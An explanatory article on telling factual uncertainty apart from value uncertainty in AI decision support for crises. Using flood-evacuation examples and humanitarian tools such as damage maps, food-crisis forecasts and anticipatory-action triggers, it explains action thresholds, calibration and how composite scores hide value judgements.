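# Separating factual uncertainty from value uncertainty in AI decision support for crises

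## What is the difference between not knowing the facts and disagreeing about values?

Decision support systems are computer programs that help people choose between actions. In a crisis, they forecast floods, rank villages for food aid or advise callers whether chest pain needs an ambulance. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI). Their advice depends on an estimate of how likely different events are and a judgement of how much each outcome matters. Either can be uncertain. *Factual uncertainty* means not knowing what has happened or will happen, such as whether a river will flood. *Value uncertainty* means being unsure, or disagreeing with others, about how much weight different outcomes deserve.

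Suppose a forecasting model puts the chance of a severe flood in a river district at 20%. The safety officer and the treasurer must decide whether to evacuate the district, and both accept that estimate. They could fail to evacuate before a flood (a *missed event*, or false negative) or evacuate when no flood comes (a *false alarm*, or false positive). They disagree about the *cost ratio*, which is how many times worse a missed event is than a false alarm. The safety officer thinks it is ten, and the treasurer thinks it is two.

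Both officials put the chance of a false alarm at 80% and count a needless evacuation as a loss of 1, so they agree that evacuating has an expected loss of 0.8. They disagree about how bad it would be to wait if the threat is real. The safety officer counts that as a loss of 10 and the treasurer as a loss of 2, so the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the safety officer and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for the treasurer. The safety officer would therefore evacuate and the treasurer would wait, even though they agree on the facts.

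The general rule follows from the same comparison. Write $p$ for the probability of the event, $c_F$ for the cost of a false alarm and $c_M$ for the cost of a missed event. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_F$ and holding back has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$. The two are equal at

$$p^{*} = \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

and above that probability acting is cheaper. This is the *action threshold*. It comes to 1/11, or 9%, for the safety officer and 1/3, or 33%, for the treasurer, and the forecast of 20% lies between them.

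Each cost in the formula measures how much worse the chosen action turned out than the best action would have been. Evacuating before a real flood therefore has a cost of zero, because it was the best action, even though the buses cost the same whether or not the flood comes. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) show in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* that other ways of presenting the payoffs reduce to this form by subtraction. One of their test cases concerns a student who may drop out. Needless support costs 100, failing to help costs 1,000, and the threshold is again 9%. They then replace the cost of needless support with a sentence about how many minutes the support takes. This leaves no threshold, so the correct response is to report the probability, say which cost is missing and decline to decide.

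Suppose instead that the two officials share a cost ratio of ten, and so a threshold of 9%, but the treasurer thinks the model leaves out a new reservoir upstream and puts the chance of a flood at 5%. One official still evacuates and the other waits, but a call to the reservoir's operator might settle this disagreement because it is about a fact. Their earlier disagreement was about how many needless evacuations they should accept to avoid one missed flood, which no call could settle.

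Better facts can still make a dispute about values harmless. With cost ratios of ten and two, the officials part ways only when the probability lies between 9% and 33%. At 3% both wait and at 60% both evacuate, with their values as far apart as ever. (Philosophers dispute whether anyone can keep the two sides wholly apart.)

### The same rule in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have used a version of this rule, called the cost-loss model, since the early twentieth century. In *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, Richardson describes a user who can pay a cost C for protection or risk a loss L. Protection costs C whatever the weather, while going without it costs pL on average, where p is the probability of the damaging weather. The user should therefore protect when p exceeds C/L.

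This formula is equivalent to the action threshold but counts the costs differently. A false alarm costs C more than doing nothing would have. A missed event costs L, but protection would have cost C, so the mistake adds L − C. With those two costs, the action threshold is C/(C + (L − C)), which is C/L. If evacuation costs 1 million and an unprepared district would lose 11 million, the threshold is 1/11 and the cost ratio, (L − C)/C, is ten, not eleven.

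Evacuation saves people but not buildings. Richardson's general version accounts for this by dividing the cost of acting by only the *avoidable* loss. If the flood would cost 30 million, of which 19 million is damage to buildings that no evacuation can prevent, the avoidable loss is 11 million and the threshold stays at 9%. The same calculation works with any consistent measure of how good or bad the outcomes are, not just money. People who particularly dread a large loss will act at lower probabilities than the threshold calculated from money.

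The few real cost-loss ratios that Richardson collects are low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A council that follows the last of these will send out its lorries when the chance of ice is at least one in eight, and on nights when the chance is exactly one in eight, seven runs in eight will be unnecessary. Roulston and Smith apply the same reasoning to the fable in *The boy who cried wolf*. The villagers incur a cost C each time they run up the hill, whether or not there is a wolf, and a loss L if they stay at home and the wolf is real. A few wasted climbs may be worthwhile if they protect the flock, and Roulston and Smith suggest that perhaps the boy's mistake was to overestimate the villagers' rationality.

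A change in values can change the best warning even when the forecast stays the same. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) uses real rainfall forecasts for Devon, England, to work out the best warning colour under two tables of losses. In both tables, giving no warning before the heaviest rain has a loss of 100. For a red warning followed by little rain, the loss is 25 for a member of the public but 70 for a forecaster, who fears embarrassment. With the same forecast probabilities, a red warning was best in the three highest of eight forecast categories under the public's losses, but in none under the forecaster's. The researchers made up both tables, so the size of this difference means little.

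### Chance, ignorance, doubt and disagreement

Factual uncertainty mixes chance with ignorance. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) separate what people *can't* know from what they *don't* know. Before a coin toss, the result is a matter of chance. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the result is a fact that nobody has seen, though the probability of heads is still one half. In the river district, it is largely a matter of chance where next week's storm will drop its rain, while a crack in the embankment is either there already or not. The action threshold applies in the same way to both kinds of uncertainty, but officials can send somebody to look at the embankment before they decide.

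The line between chance and ignorance is less firm than the coin example suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. The same uncertainty can therefore count as chance in one model and as ignorance in another. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same argument about noise that a richer model could explain. Published definitions of ignorance also conflict. Suppose one forecaster is certain of a flood, another is certain there will be none, and officials think each is equally likely to be right. *Position* (2025) shows that one definition counts this as great ignorance because the forecasters disagree, while another counts it as almost none because only two forecasts remain.

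More data does not always reduce ignorance, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) uses a constructed case to prove that some ignorance remains however much of the usual data is collected, but disappears after a single observation of a different kind. One inspection of the embankment might settle the matter, while fifty more years of rainfall records would reveal nothing about it. Knowing which observation would change the 20%, and whether anyone can make it in time, therefore matters more to the officials than how the uncertainty is labelled.

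The evidence behind the 20% may also be strong or weak. If a known trickster supplied the coin, "one half" deserves less trust. Van der Bles and colleagues treat that doubt about the evidence separately from doubt about the result. *Confidence in a probability* means how well the evidence and models support the number, not how high the number is.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* covers cases where people "do not know or cannot agree on" how to weigh outcomes. Not knowing and not agreeing are different problems. A mayor who wavers between a cost ratio of two and one of ten is uncertain, while the safety officer and the treasurer may each be quite sure and still disagree. Richardson describes a way to help the mayor by offering hypothetical choices between a certain outcome and a gamble on the best or the worst one, until a preference emerges. Here, the mayor would be asked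 what chance of a flood would make evacuating and waiting equally acceptable, and the answer is the mayor's threshold. Asking the two officials the same questions would only show more exactly how they disagree. They need a vote, a standing rule or a superior to settle it.

If the officials average their views, the result depends on how they state them. If they state how many times worse a missed flood is than a needless evacuation, two and ten average to six, which gives a threshold of 14%, so at 20% the district evacuates. If they instead state how bad a needless evacuation is relative to a missed flood, the same views become a half and a tenth, which average to 0.3. The threshold is then 23%, and the district waits. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which infers cost ratios from the choices that language models make in emergency triage, notes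 that choices determine only the ratio of the costs, not their absolute scale. An average needs a common scale, and choosing one already determines how much each official's view counts. The mayor would have the same difficulty averaging two states of mind.

### How good are the probabilities?

Suppose the district has kept a record of 100 earlier forecasts, ten of which preceded a severe flood.

| Stated chance | Forecasts | Severe floods |
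|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 1 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 |

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The forecasts here are perfectly calibrated. For example, three of the 30 forecasts at 10% preceded a flood. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank likelier cases above less likely ones, even if the stated probabilities are wrong. If we randomly draw one of the ten forecasts that preceded a flood and one of the 90 that didn't, the flood forecast has the higher probability 80% of the time, counting ties as half.

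A model can have either quality without the other. If every stated chance in the table were doubled, the ranking would stay the same, but floods would follow only four in ten of the "80%" forecasts. A model that gave 10% on all 100 occasions would be well calibrated overall but would not distinguish dangerous weeks from safe ones.

The next table shows the results of applying different thresholds to the original forecasts. The last two columns add up the errors as each official would weight them, with a false alarm counted as 1.

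| Evacuate above | Missed events | False alarms | Total cost, safety officer (ratio 10) | Total cost, treasurer (ratio 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1 of 10 | 41 of 90 | 51 | 43 |
| 17% | 4 of 10 | 14 of 90 | 54 | 22 |
| 33% | 6 of 10 | 6 of 90 | 66 | 18 |

Each official does best at their own threshold. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the share of floods caught against the share of floodless occasions that brought a false alarm, with one point for every threshold. Here it runs from 40% caught with 7% false alarms, at the treasurer's threshold, to 90% caught with 46% false alarms, at the safety officer's. An official's values determine which point on the curve to choose, but the district needs better forecasts to improve the curve itself. The usual summary of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, explains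 that it runs from 0.5 for no ability to discriminate to 1.0 for perfect ranking. The AUC for the district's record is 0.80, the same as in the random draw.

Poor calibration can look like a difference in values. If the treasurer receives the doubled probabilities and still acts at 33%, the district will also evacuate when the true chance is 20%. It will miss four floods and raise 14 false alarms, exactly as if the treasurer's cost ratio were five. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a medical case of this. Two British models of heart-disease risk had almost the same AUC, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At the same 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other would select 206. A doctor who saw only the two lists might think someone had chosen a more cautious policy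 for the longer one.

### What a bare recommendation leaves out

A one-word recommendation from an adviser, human or machine, doesn't reveal the probability estimate or the value judgment behind it. "Evacuate" fits a 20% chance of disaster if failing to evacuate in time is judged ten times as bad as evacuating needlessly, and it fits a 40% chance if failing is judged twice as bad. An official who objects can't tell whether to ask for another gauge reading or to argue about priorities. Advisers who agree may also do so for different reasons. One who judges failing to evacuate ten times as bad may say "wait" because the chance is only 5%, while another who judges it twice as bad may say "wait" at 20%. If new readings bring both estimates to 25%, the first will call for evacuation and the second won't, and nobody who heard only "wait" could have predicted the split.

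A single priority score also mixes facts with values. If the score multiplies probability by weight, a 2 may stand for a 20% chance of something weighted ten or a 50% chance of something weighted four. A fall to 1 doesn't show whether the rain has eased or somebody has changed the weights. A tool that Economou and colleagues studied at the UK Met Office similarly combined likelihood and impact into one colour to suggest warnings, with no explicit statement of how bad a false alarm or a missed event would be.

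The remedy for a bad recommendation depends on whether the system misjudged the facts or the values. Yamin and colleagues argue that an emergency triage system that fails to recognise emergencies needs better diagnostic ability, while one that badly weighs missed emergencies against false alarms needs explicit priorities. A language model that isn't told how to weigh these errors still chooses as though it had been, so a test that records only its unprompted recommendations cannot show which problem it has.

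Yes-or-no advice also serves some people much better than others. In Richardson's study of a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead, users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 gained up to 40% of what a perfect forecast would have given them, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. Probability forecasts did better for every user. Part of this advantage came from using many model runs instead of one, but much of the advantage disappeared when everyone had to act at the same probability threshold.

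The comparison of evacuating with waiting leaves out other options, such as moving only the hospital tonight or waiting six hours for the next reading. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calculations of this kind need a known list of options and outcomes, which many real decisions lack. They add that when a tool offers one output to accept or reject, the AI in effect makes the choice. Officials who can see the 20% and the cost ratio behind the advice have some basis for judging whether moving the hospital alone would be enough.

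## What do AI systems used in crises report today?

The two officials in the river district had a probability to work with, but many AI tools in humanitarian work instead give their users a flagged district on a map, a damage class for each building, a risk score or a page of text. Developers sometimes report the model's confidence too. None of the published accounts discussed here mentions a cost ratio, although someone had to weigh missed events against false alarms, often when setting the threshold for flagging a district.

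### Flags and damage maps

The simplest output is a flag. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026), an article on the Humanitarian Practice Network's website, describes a system that flagged districts in Bangladesh during monsoon planning. The developers combined rainfall records with floodplain maps and trained a model to detect when rainfall began to resemble the conditions before earlier floods. The model flagged districts where the risk seemed to be rising above the seasonal norm, but it didn't predict how deep the water would be. In some cases the flags brought discussions forward by several days, which gave teams time to consider moving supplies closer. Utkar writes for Omdena, which builds such tools, and gives no accuracy figures.

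A flag is either on or off, so it doesn't show how far a district is past the cut-off or how good the evidence was. In Bangladesh, rain gauges covered the country unevenly, some records had gaps, and the model's confidence fell when extreme weather departed from past patterns. Utkar concludes that people who know the rivers must keep interpreting the output and need to know how confident the model is.

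The cut-off is also an action threshold. Flagging every district with at least a 10% chance of flooding implies that a missed flood is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a cut-off of 25% implies that it is three times as bad. A low cut-off makes sense when a flag leads only to a meeting. If a ministry later starts evacuating every flagged district, it will be using a cut-off chosen when false alarms did much less harm.

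Measuring risk against the seasonal norm is another choice. Suppose the chance of a flood rises from 2% to 8% in one district and stays at its usual 30% in another. The system flags the district at 8% but may not flag the one at 30%. This suits a team that wants to know what has changed, but a team deciding where to keep its boats needs to know where a flood is more likely.

Damage maps describe events that have already happened, so their uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge rather than chance. The usual method compares satellite images from before and after the disaster, using a model trained on labelled examples of damaged and undamaged buildings. DISHA, a United Nations project led by UN Global Pulse, developed such a system with Google Research. The UN's satellite centre, UNOSAT, began using it in late 2025 and has since deployed it 11 times in nine countries.

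When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the system gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings. UN Global Pulse reports similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.94 between the AI's assessments and analysts' manual assessments, where 1 means identical. These similarity scores are good evidence that the system finds the worst-hit areas, but they don't give the probability that a particular building is classified correctly. The measure is r², which UN Global Pulse says comes from correlating the two maps. A squared correlation would also reach 1 if the AI found exactly half of the damaged buildings in every neighbourhood.

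The system mainly detects buildings that are destroyed or severely damaged, and the comparison allowed for that. The UN Development Programme used the maps to locate the debris and estimate its weight, 4.8 million tonnes, within days instead of weeks. Counting wrecked buildings suits that purpose, but an agency handing out roofing sheets would need a different map, because this one may miss houses that have lost part of their roof. Utkar adds that models trained on buildings in a few places are less reliable elsewhere and can mistake shadows or debris for structural damage.

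### Risk scores and their weights

A composite score adds several measurements together, so it needs weights. Utkar describes crisis-impact indicators that combine data on conflict, displacement, food security and the environment. Analysts use them to compare regions and see where the combined pressures are growing. The article gives neither the weights nor a margin of error.

In Nigeria, a narrower tool analyses market prices and rainfall to flag unusual price movements before an obvious spike, so that monitoring teams can look more closely at the districts where they occur. Somebody has to decide how unusual a movement must be to be flagged. The choice of data also favours people who buy their food, since a family that lives on its own harvest can go hungry without affecting market prices.

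The following example uses invented numbers. Three districts have scores from 0 to 10 for conflict, hunger and flooding, and the composite score is a weighted average.

| District | Conflict | Hunger | Flooding | Equal weights | Conflict counts double | Hunger counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 2 | 5 | 9 | **5.3** | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Border | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5.0 | **6.0** | 4.8 |
| Hill | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.7 | 4.3 | **5.5** |

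River ranks first with equal weights, Border if conflict counts double, and Hill if hunger counts double, even though the data on the districts are the same each time. An official who sees only "River 5.3, Border 5.0" can't tell that the order depends on treating a point of flooding as equal to a point of conflict. The order is also weak on factual grounds, because one extra point on any of Border's three measurements would close the gap.

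Changing the scale of a score can change how much it counts, even if its assigned weight stays the same. Suppose 20 violent incidents a month earn the maximum conflict score of 10, and a technician raises that threshold to 40 so that the index also works in a more violent country. Every conflict score halves. With equal weights, Border's overall score falls to 3.5, and it drops from second place to last.

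Suppose instead that the scale stays the same but half of the incidents in Border go unreported. Its conflict score again falls from 9 to 4.5 and its composite score to 3.5, which again puts it last. The same composite score can result from a judgement about how much violence matters or from missing reports, for example because a phone line is broken.

### Places with little data can look safer than they are

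The most important finding in Utkar's article is that missing reports sometimes made risk indicators lower than conditions on the ground suggested. In conflict-affected and remote regions, reports of displacement often arrived late or incomplete, and the frequency and reliability of market price collection varied. In several instances, the places with the weakest data were also the most vulnerable, so an agency that followed the indicators could have passed over people because it knew little about them. Utkar advises flagging regions with weak data for closer review instead of treating them as low priority.

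An index could also report a range. If analysts know the reports from Border cover between half and all of the incidents, a recorded conflict score of 4.5 means a true score between 4.5 and 9. The composite score then lies between 3.5 and 5.0, and Border may rank anywhere from last to second. Whether to assume the worst or use a day of helicopter time to find out depends partly on how bad it would be to overlook the district, which is a question of value.

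Developers can instead fill the gaps with estimates. Omdena's *Crisis Impact Forecaster for Empowering Humanitarian Decisions*, a proof of concept for analysts at the humanitarian analysis organisation ACAPS, predicts missing data points from historical and contextual data. An estimate is usually better than counting a blank as zero. But if a district was calm until last month, a model trained on its history may fill the gap with a number typical of calm periods, and a user who can't tell estimates from observations will have no reason to doubt it.

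Missing data can be mistaken for a real finding. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) has produced hunger forecasts for governments and aid organisations for 40 years. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) describes how FEWS NET tried to track livestock in East Africa from satellite images. The satellites took their pictures at noon, when cattle shelter under trees, so analysts saw no cattle. More noon images would have repeated the error, but a local herder could have explained it.

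People also falsify data. WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security* warns that armed groups and others involved in conflicts intentionally alter it. Dave English, FEWS NET's principal data engineer, told The Independent that governments can inflate crop yields in national statistics. A model trained on the inflated yields would underestimate hunger, and no margin of error calculated from the same statistics could reveal why.

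The supply of data is also shrinking. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *When crises disappear from view* (2026) reports that funding cuts and falling survey coverage have made vulnerable people less visible in countries such as Somalia and Nigeria. In August 2026, FEWS NET stopped providing data on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen. In those three countries, 38.1 million people are expected to face a food crisis or worse this year, according to *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation* (2026).

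### Forecasts of food crises

Some food-crisis models produce numbers that users can compare with later assessments. Most use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale on which Phase 3 is a crisis and Phase 5 is famine. Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis* describes a model by IFPRI and its partners that uses more than 100 indicators to estimate the share of people in each phase in 60 countries. CGIAR, the agricultural research network that includes IFPRI, says the model forecasts up to a year ahead. Its developers found that a 10% increase in conflict intensity corresponds to a 31% chance that people in Phase 2 will move to Phase 3 or worse.

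The share of people in each phase is a factual estimate, but ranking districts by these shares requires a judgement about severity. Suppose two districts have the same population. In the first, 40% of people are in Phase 3 and 5% are in Phase 4. In the second, 15% are in Phase 3 and 20% are in Phase 4. The common measure of "Phase 3 or worse" ranks the first district higher, by 45% to 35%. If each person in Phase 4 counts three times as much as a person in Phase 3, the second ranks higher, by 75 to 55. The common measure also involves a judgement about severity, because it gives a person in Phase 4 the same weight as a person in the less severe Phase 3.

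The World Food Programme (WFP) can reach only one in ten people in need in Somalia. allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026), a UN News report, describes how the agency uses its HungerMap Live platform to decide which communities to help first. The platform analyses data on rainfall, flood risk, prices, conflict and nutrition. Its AI tools helped staff identify urgent need in Burhakaba district, where WFP then gave food assistance to 48,000 people. The report doesn't mention a margin of error or how WFP compares a small group in extreme need with a larger group in less danger. Simon Renk, who leads WFP's analysis in Somalia, said that the tools help the agency "to prioritise with stronger evidence" but don't make the shortage of support acceptable.

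Other systems search the news for earlier signals. *Reading between the lines*, by Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues, presents a system that predicts food crises up to 12 months ahead. *AI and Global Food Security*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes ZeroHungerAI, a World Bank project that uses language models to turn local news into data. Such systems may detect a price surge before it appears in official statistics, but a district without reporters could look quiet for the same reason that Border did.

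Experts disagree about where these forecasts are most useful. Swanson, Curtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using AI to Fight World Hunger*, an article funded by Google's charitable arm, that AI can combine sources in fragile or data-scarce regions in ways that people can't manage unaided. They also expect it to automate the forecast triggers that release aid. Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security*. They recommend using AI to improve monitoring and forecasting where data is plentiful, and warn that uncritical use could cause "costly, dangerous mistakes". At least two of them work for FEWS NET, whose analysts such models might replace, but another, Yanyan Liu, helped build the IFPRI model. Liu told the news site Devex that it could help fill gaps in conflict areas where nobody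 can go.

The disagreement is hard to settle because the places that most need an estimate have the least data to check it against. IFPRI's developers tested their model against published IPC estimates. A good result shows that the model agrees with IPC teams where those teams have worked, but it is much weaker evidence of the model's accuracy in districts that no team has assessed. Button raises a similar problem with moving a model from the Horn of Africa, where many people live by herding, to Latin America, where coffee farming or mining may matter more. A sudden shock, such as the loss of wheat and fertiliser exports during the war in Ukraine, may also be unlike anything in the training data.

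The IPC estimates contain judgements of their own. Michelson, in research described by the University of Illinois, found that IPC teams tend to be more conservative when their indicators conflict. If that means choosing the milder of two plausible phases, a model that learns to match their decisions will learn the same habit. Its forecasts could then look well calibrated against IPC estimates while underestimating hunger. (The role of judgement in classifying famine is a larger subject.)

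For *Responsibly developing data-driven models for humanitarian decision-making*, Roelvink, Liem and Comes (2025) spent a year working with the IPC, studying how its analysts update their assessments and what information they need. They then evaluated existing models against those needs and found "clear mismatches and shortcomings" in the usual ways of developing such models and in the existing frameworks for responsible AI. A central difficulty is working out how a shock will affect the local population. An analyst who knows that rainfall is 30% below normal still has to determine which households will run short of food. Roelvink and colleagues want models that produce results people can understand and act on, and that embody humanitarian values. This last aim makes it especially important to show which values a model contains.

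FEWS NET's own analysts show more of their reasoning. Each month they describe current conditions, state their assumptions about household food and income, and project up to eight months ahead how many people will need help. They then list events that could change the forecast, such as a failed rainy season, so a reader who thinks the rains will fail can see which part of the forecast to question. FEWS NET plans to give field analysts AI tools built around the same kind of explicit assumptions. WorldPop reports that Anderson and colleagues also recommend having independent auditors accredit models before anyone uses them to guide preparedness decisions.

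### Written analysis and AISHA

A written analysis can include the doubts that a flag leaves out, and the humanitarian organisation iMMAP has designed a system called AISHA to write such analyses. *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026) describes it as an "agentic superforecaster", roughly a language-model system that carries out a series of steps and estimates probabilities. It scans varied sources, checks them against one another and bases its text on the passages it retrieves. It then generates rival interpretations, assigns confidence levels and states its assumptions. Human analysts take part at critical stages.

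In the river district, a sudden jump in the water level might mean that heavy rain has fallen upstream or that the gauge has broken. Officials who saw both explanations would know to check a second gauge before arguing about anything else.

iMMAP has piloted AISHA for rapid analysis, for setting operational priorities and for discussions about *anticipatory action*, which is aid released on a forecast under a plan agreed in advance. Pizzini and colleagues, who all work for iMMAP, say the results indicate that such systems can reduce cognitive overload, make analysts' judgements easier to trace and help turn complex risk information into action. They give no figures, and iMMAP does not appear to have published an accuracy record elsewhere. That is a notable gap for a "superforecaster", a word that usually refers to people with an unusually good record of scored predictions. iMMAP could start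 such a record by saving each probability and later adding what happened, which would eventually produce a table like the river district's.

The confidence levels also need definitions. Without them, an official may take "low confidence in flooding" to mean that a flood is unlikely, and stand down when there is just little evidence.

Even a careful set of rival interpretations doesn't determine which town should get the boats first. AISHA's developers describe in some detail how it handles uncertainty about facts, but they don't mention asking users for a cost ratio or any other priorities. This problem is more obvious in plans written by a language model. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) describes DisasterResponseGPT, which uses response guidelines to generate several plans within seconds for a person to check. If every plan sends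 the first boats to the hospital, the user may never notice that they could have gone to the school instead.

### How far does AI guide decisions?

Domfeh and Dancy reviewed 51 peer-reviewed studies of people working with AI in disasters. The systems in these studies support decisions, coordinate people and supplies, try to earn users' trust, or run simulations and training. The review is better evidence of what researchers have built than of how often agencies rely on these systems. Some studies present concepts with little testing. The reviewers also point to limited training data, heavy dependence on experts, and doubts about whether the systems will work in other kinds of disaster.

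AIDR sorts social media messages using a model trained on a small sample that people have labelled. During the response to an earthquake in Pakistan, it reached an AUC of 0.80, the same as the river district's forecasts, though a good AUC doesn't guarantee good calibration. Utkar describes similar tools that extract a message's location, type of need and urgency. Labelling a message "urgent" combines an estimate of what has happened with a judgement about which needs can't wait, so two agencies could reasonably want different labels for the same message.

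Domfeh and Dancy also describe an experiment on how people use AI predictions under time pressure. When the AI was wrong, participants disagreed with it 48% of the time if they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% of the time if they had 25 seconds. The experimenters then gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low and less when it was high. This, together with explanations, made the joint decisions more accurate. A crisis team could likewise use a model's stated confidence to decide which cases to spend more time on, but it would then spend less time on cases where the model was confident and wrong.

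The International Rescue Committee (2026), which aids people displaced by conflict and disaster, reported nearly a dozen AI initiatives in July. A separate overview, International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis*, counts 20 projects. They include tools to help diagnose mpox, plan vaccine deliveries, support teachers and identify victims of human trafficking. Most of them help staff or the public with particular tasks and don't rank districts for aid. In early pilots for its Signpost information service, AI responses met quality standards about 75% of the time, and the International Rescue Committee required staff to review them before sharing. (Public chatbots raise further problems when false reports are circulating.)

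The project closest to the river district's problem is "Follow the Forecasts", which combines climate forecasts, an analysis of who is vulnerable and AI-enabled systems to help households before a disaster. The International Rescue Committee says the project has already helped thousands of households prepare for climate shocks, but gives no figures for missed events or false alarms. The forecast supplies a probability, while the vulnerability analysis affects who receives help. Two households with the same chance of flooding may therefore be treated differently, perhaps because one includes a person who can't walk. That may well be the right priority, but the other household would need to see both the forecast and the vulnerability analysis to know why it wasn't chosen.

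## How certain must a forecast be before anyone acts on it?

Anticipatory action, such as "Follow the Forecasts", needs a *trigger*, the forecast level at which aid goes out. Whoever sets the trigger is choosing between more false alarms and more missed events, often months before a storm.

### From forecast to payment

In Madagascar, members of Start Network, an international group of aid organisations, write their plans before the cyclone season and set money aside in a fund called Start Ready. If a forecast from the national weather service meets the trigger, the fund pays members to carry out their plans, or repays those who already have. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipating tropical cyclones in Madagascar* also describes two alerts from February 2022 under the network's Start Fund. The first, for Cyclone Batsirai, came four days before the storm reached land, and it released £419,046. This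 was the Start Fund's first alert for a tropical cyclone ahead of landfall.

According to Start Network's *Start Fund Pilot Anticipation of Cyclones* (2023), the network's members worked with the London School of Economics on a risk matrix that sorts approaching cyclones into risk levels and prompts an alert. They also adjusted the Start Fund's alert procedure and briefed its decision makers before the season began.

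De Boer, Matanó and colleagues (2026), in *Interdisciplinary perspectives on multi-risk Anticipatory Action*, counted 107 such plans in 2023 and 154 in 2024, of which 81% covered a single hazard such as floods. The United Nations' humanitarian office estimates that each dollar spent this way could yield up to seven dollars in avoided losses and other benefits, but a plan can also cost money and deliver nothing.

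In Turkana, Kenya, an eight-person team from the International Rescue Committee spent six months preparing for a drought or flood. The team registered 1,300 households for cash payments and monitored the government's forecasts, but these never reached the threshold, so no household received any cash. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $112,000. The team may have set a sensible threshold in a year without a disaster, but a threshold that was far too high would have produced the same result. One season isn't enough to tell which it was.

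### The cost ratio behind a trigger

In *Managing basis risks effectively*, Thompson and Gibbins (2026) use a 75% trigger to explain what an agency accepts when it chooses a trigger level. Their paper is mainly conceptual but draws on 28 survey responses and six interviews with people who work on such schemes. They warn that the sample may not be representative and don't use it to estimate how common any view is.

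If forecasts are well calibrated and the agency acts when the chance of a disaster reaches 75%, a disaster will follow about three-quarters of the alerts. The rest will be false alarms, even though nobody has made a mistake. If a disaster followed every alert in a long series, the forecasters would have been understating the danger. Over just four alerts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 68%.

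Thompson and Gibbins dislike the term "false alarm" because it implies a fault, when no agency can act ahead of uncertain events without sometimes acting needlessly. But their respondents said that such cases were hard to explain and that repeated errors eroded trust. The public may also miss the uncertainty in a forecast entirely. The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, wrote in 2026 that people easily take a "70% chance" of heavy rain as near-certainty until the rain fails to arrive.

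The action-threshold formula can be used in reverse to find the ratio of harms that a trigger implies. A 75% trigger minimizes expected harm only if a missed event is a third as bad as a false alarm. That's a startling position for an aid agency, because it treats a needless delivery of tarpaulins as three times as bad as leaving families without them in a flood.

The agency may have good reasons for a trigger that high. It might be able to wait a day for a better forecast and still deliver the tarpaulins in time, so holding back at 60% wouldn't mean abandoning anyone. It might also have money for only one delivery this year, so a false alarm now would leave nothing for a real flood later. The harm from a false alarm would then include the harm to people in that later flood. If the agency has reasons like these, it can state them, and others can check whether the calculations support 75%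 or something nearer 30%. If it has none, it may have chosen 75% because the number sounds prudent.

The trigger also doesn't determine how many disasters the agency will miss. Thompson and Gibbins point out that this depends on how common the disasters are and how often they follow forecasts below the trigger. In the river district's record of 100 forecasts, the highest probability was 40%, so a 75% trigger would never have released any money. The agency would have missed all ten floods, even though the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. If forecasts rarely reach the trigger, choosing it amounts to deciding not to act early.

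### Three trade-offs

Thompson and Gibbins identify three trade-offs in the design of a scheme: confidence against lead time, accuracy against simplicity, and adaptability against consistency.

Forecasts usually become more certain as an event approaches, but agencies have fewer ways to respond. If it takes three days to move boats into place and the forecast reaches the trigger only two days ahead, the boats will arrive too late. The agency could store boats nearby, pay for research into better forecasts, or lower the trigger. Lowering the trigger requires no new equipment or science, but it means more false alarms. Agencies often have only two or three days to act before a cyclone, and until recently that was usually too little time.

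Slower disasters leave more time to act, but they don't necessarily make people more willing to use it. 3BL Media's *East Africa Knows El Niño Is Coming. Will We Act in Time?* (2026), an article by Rotimy Djossaya, warned in November that a very strong El Niño was on its way to East Africa. Forecasts could already show where hunger was likely to follow, but it was unclear whether governments and donors would act before it did.

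With graded triggers, an agency can check which staff are available and send out information when a flood is only somewhat likely, then set up shelters or evacuate people as confidence grows. This follows from the cost-loss rule. If phoning the staff costs £500 and would save £50,000 in a flood, the calls are worth making at any probability above 1%. Some respondents also wanted a way to cancel a response when a later forecast improved. Thompson and Gibbins think this could help, provided the conditions for cancelling don't make the agency switch back and forth with every update.

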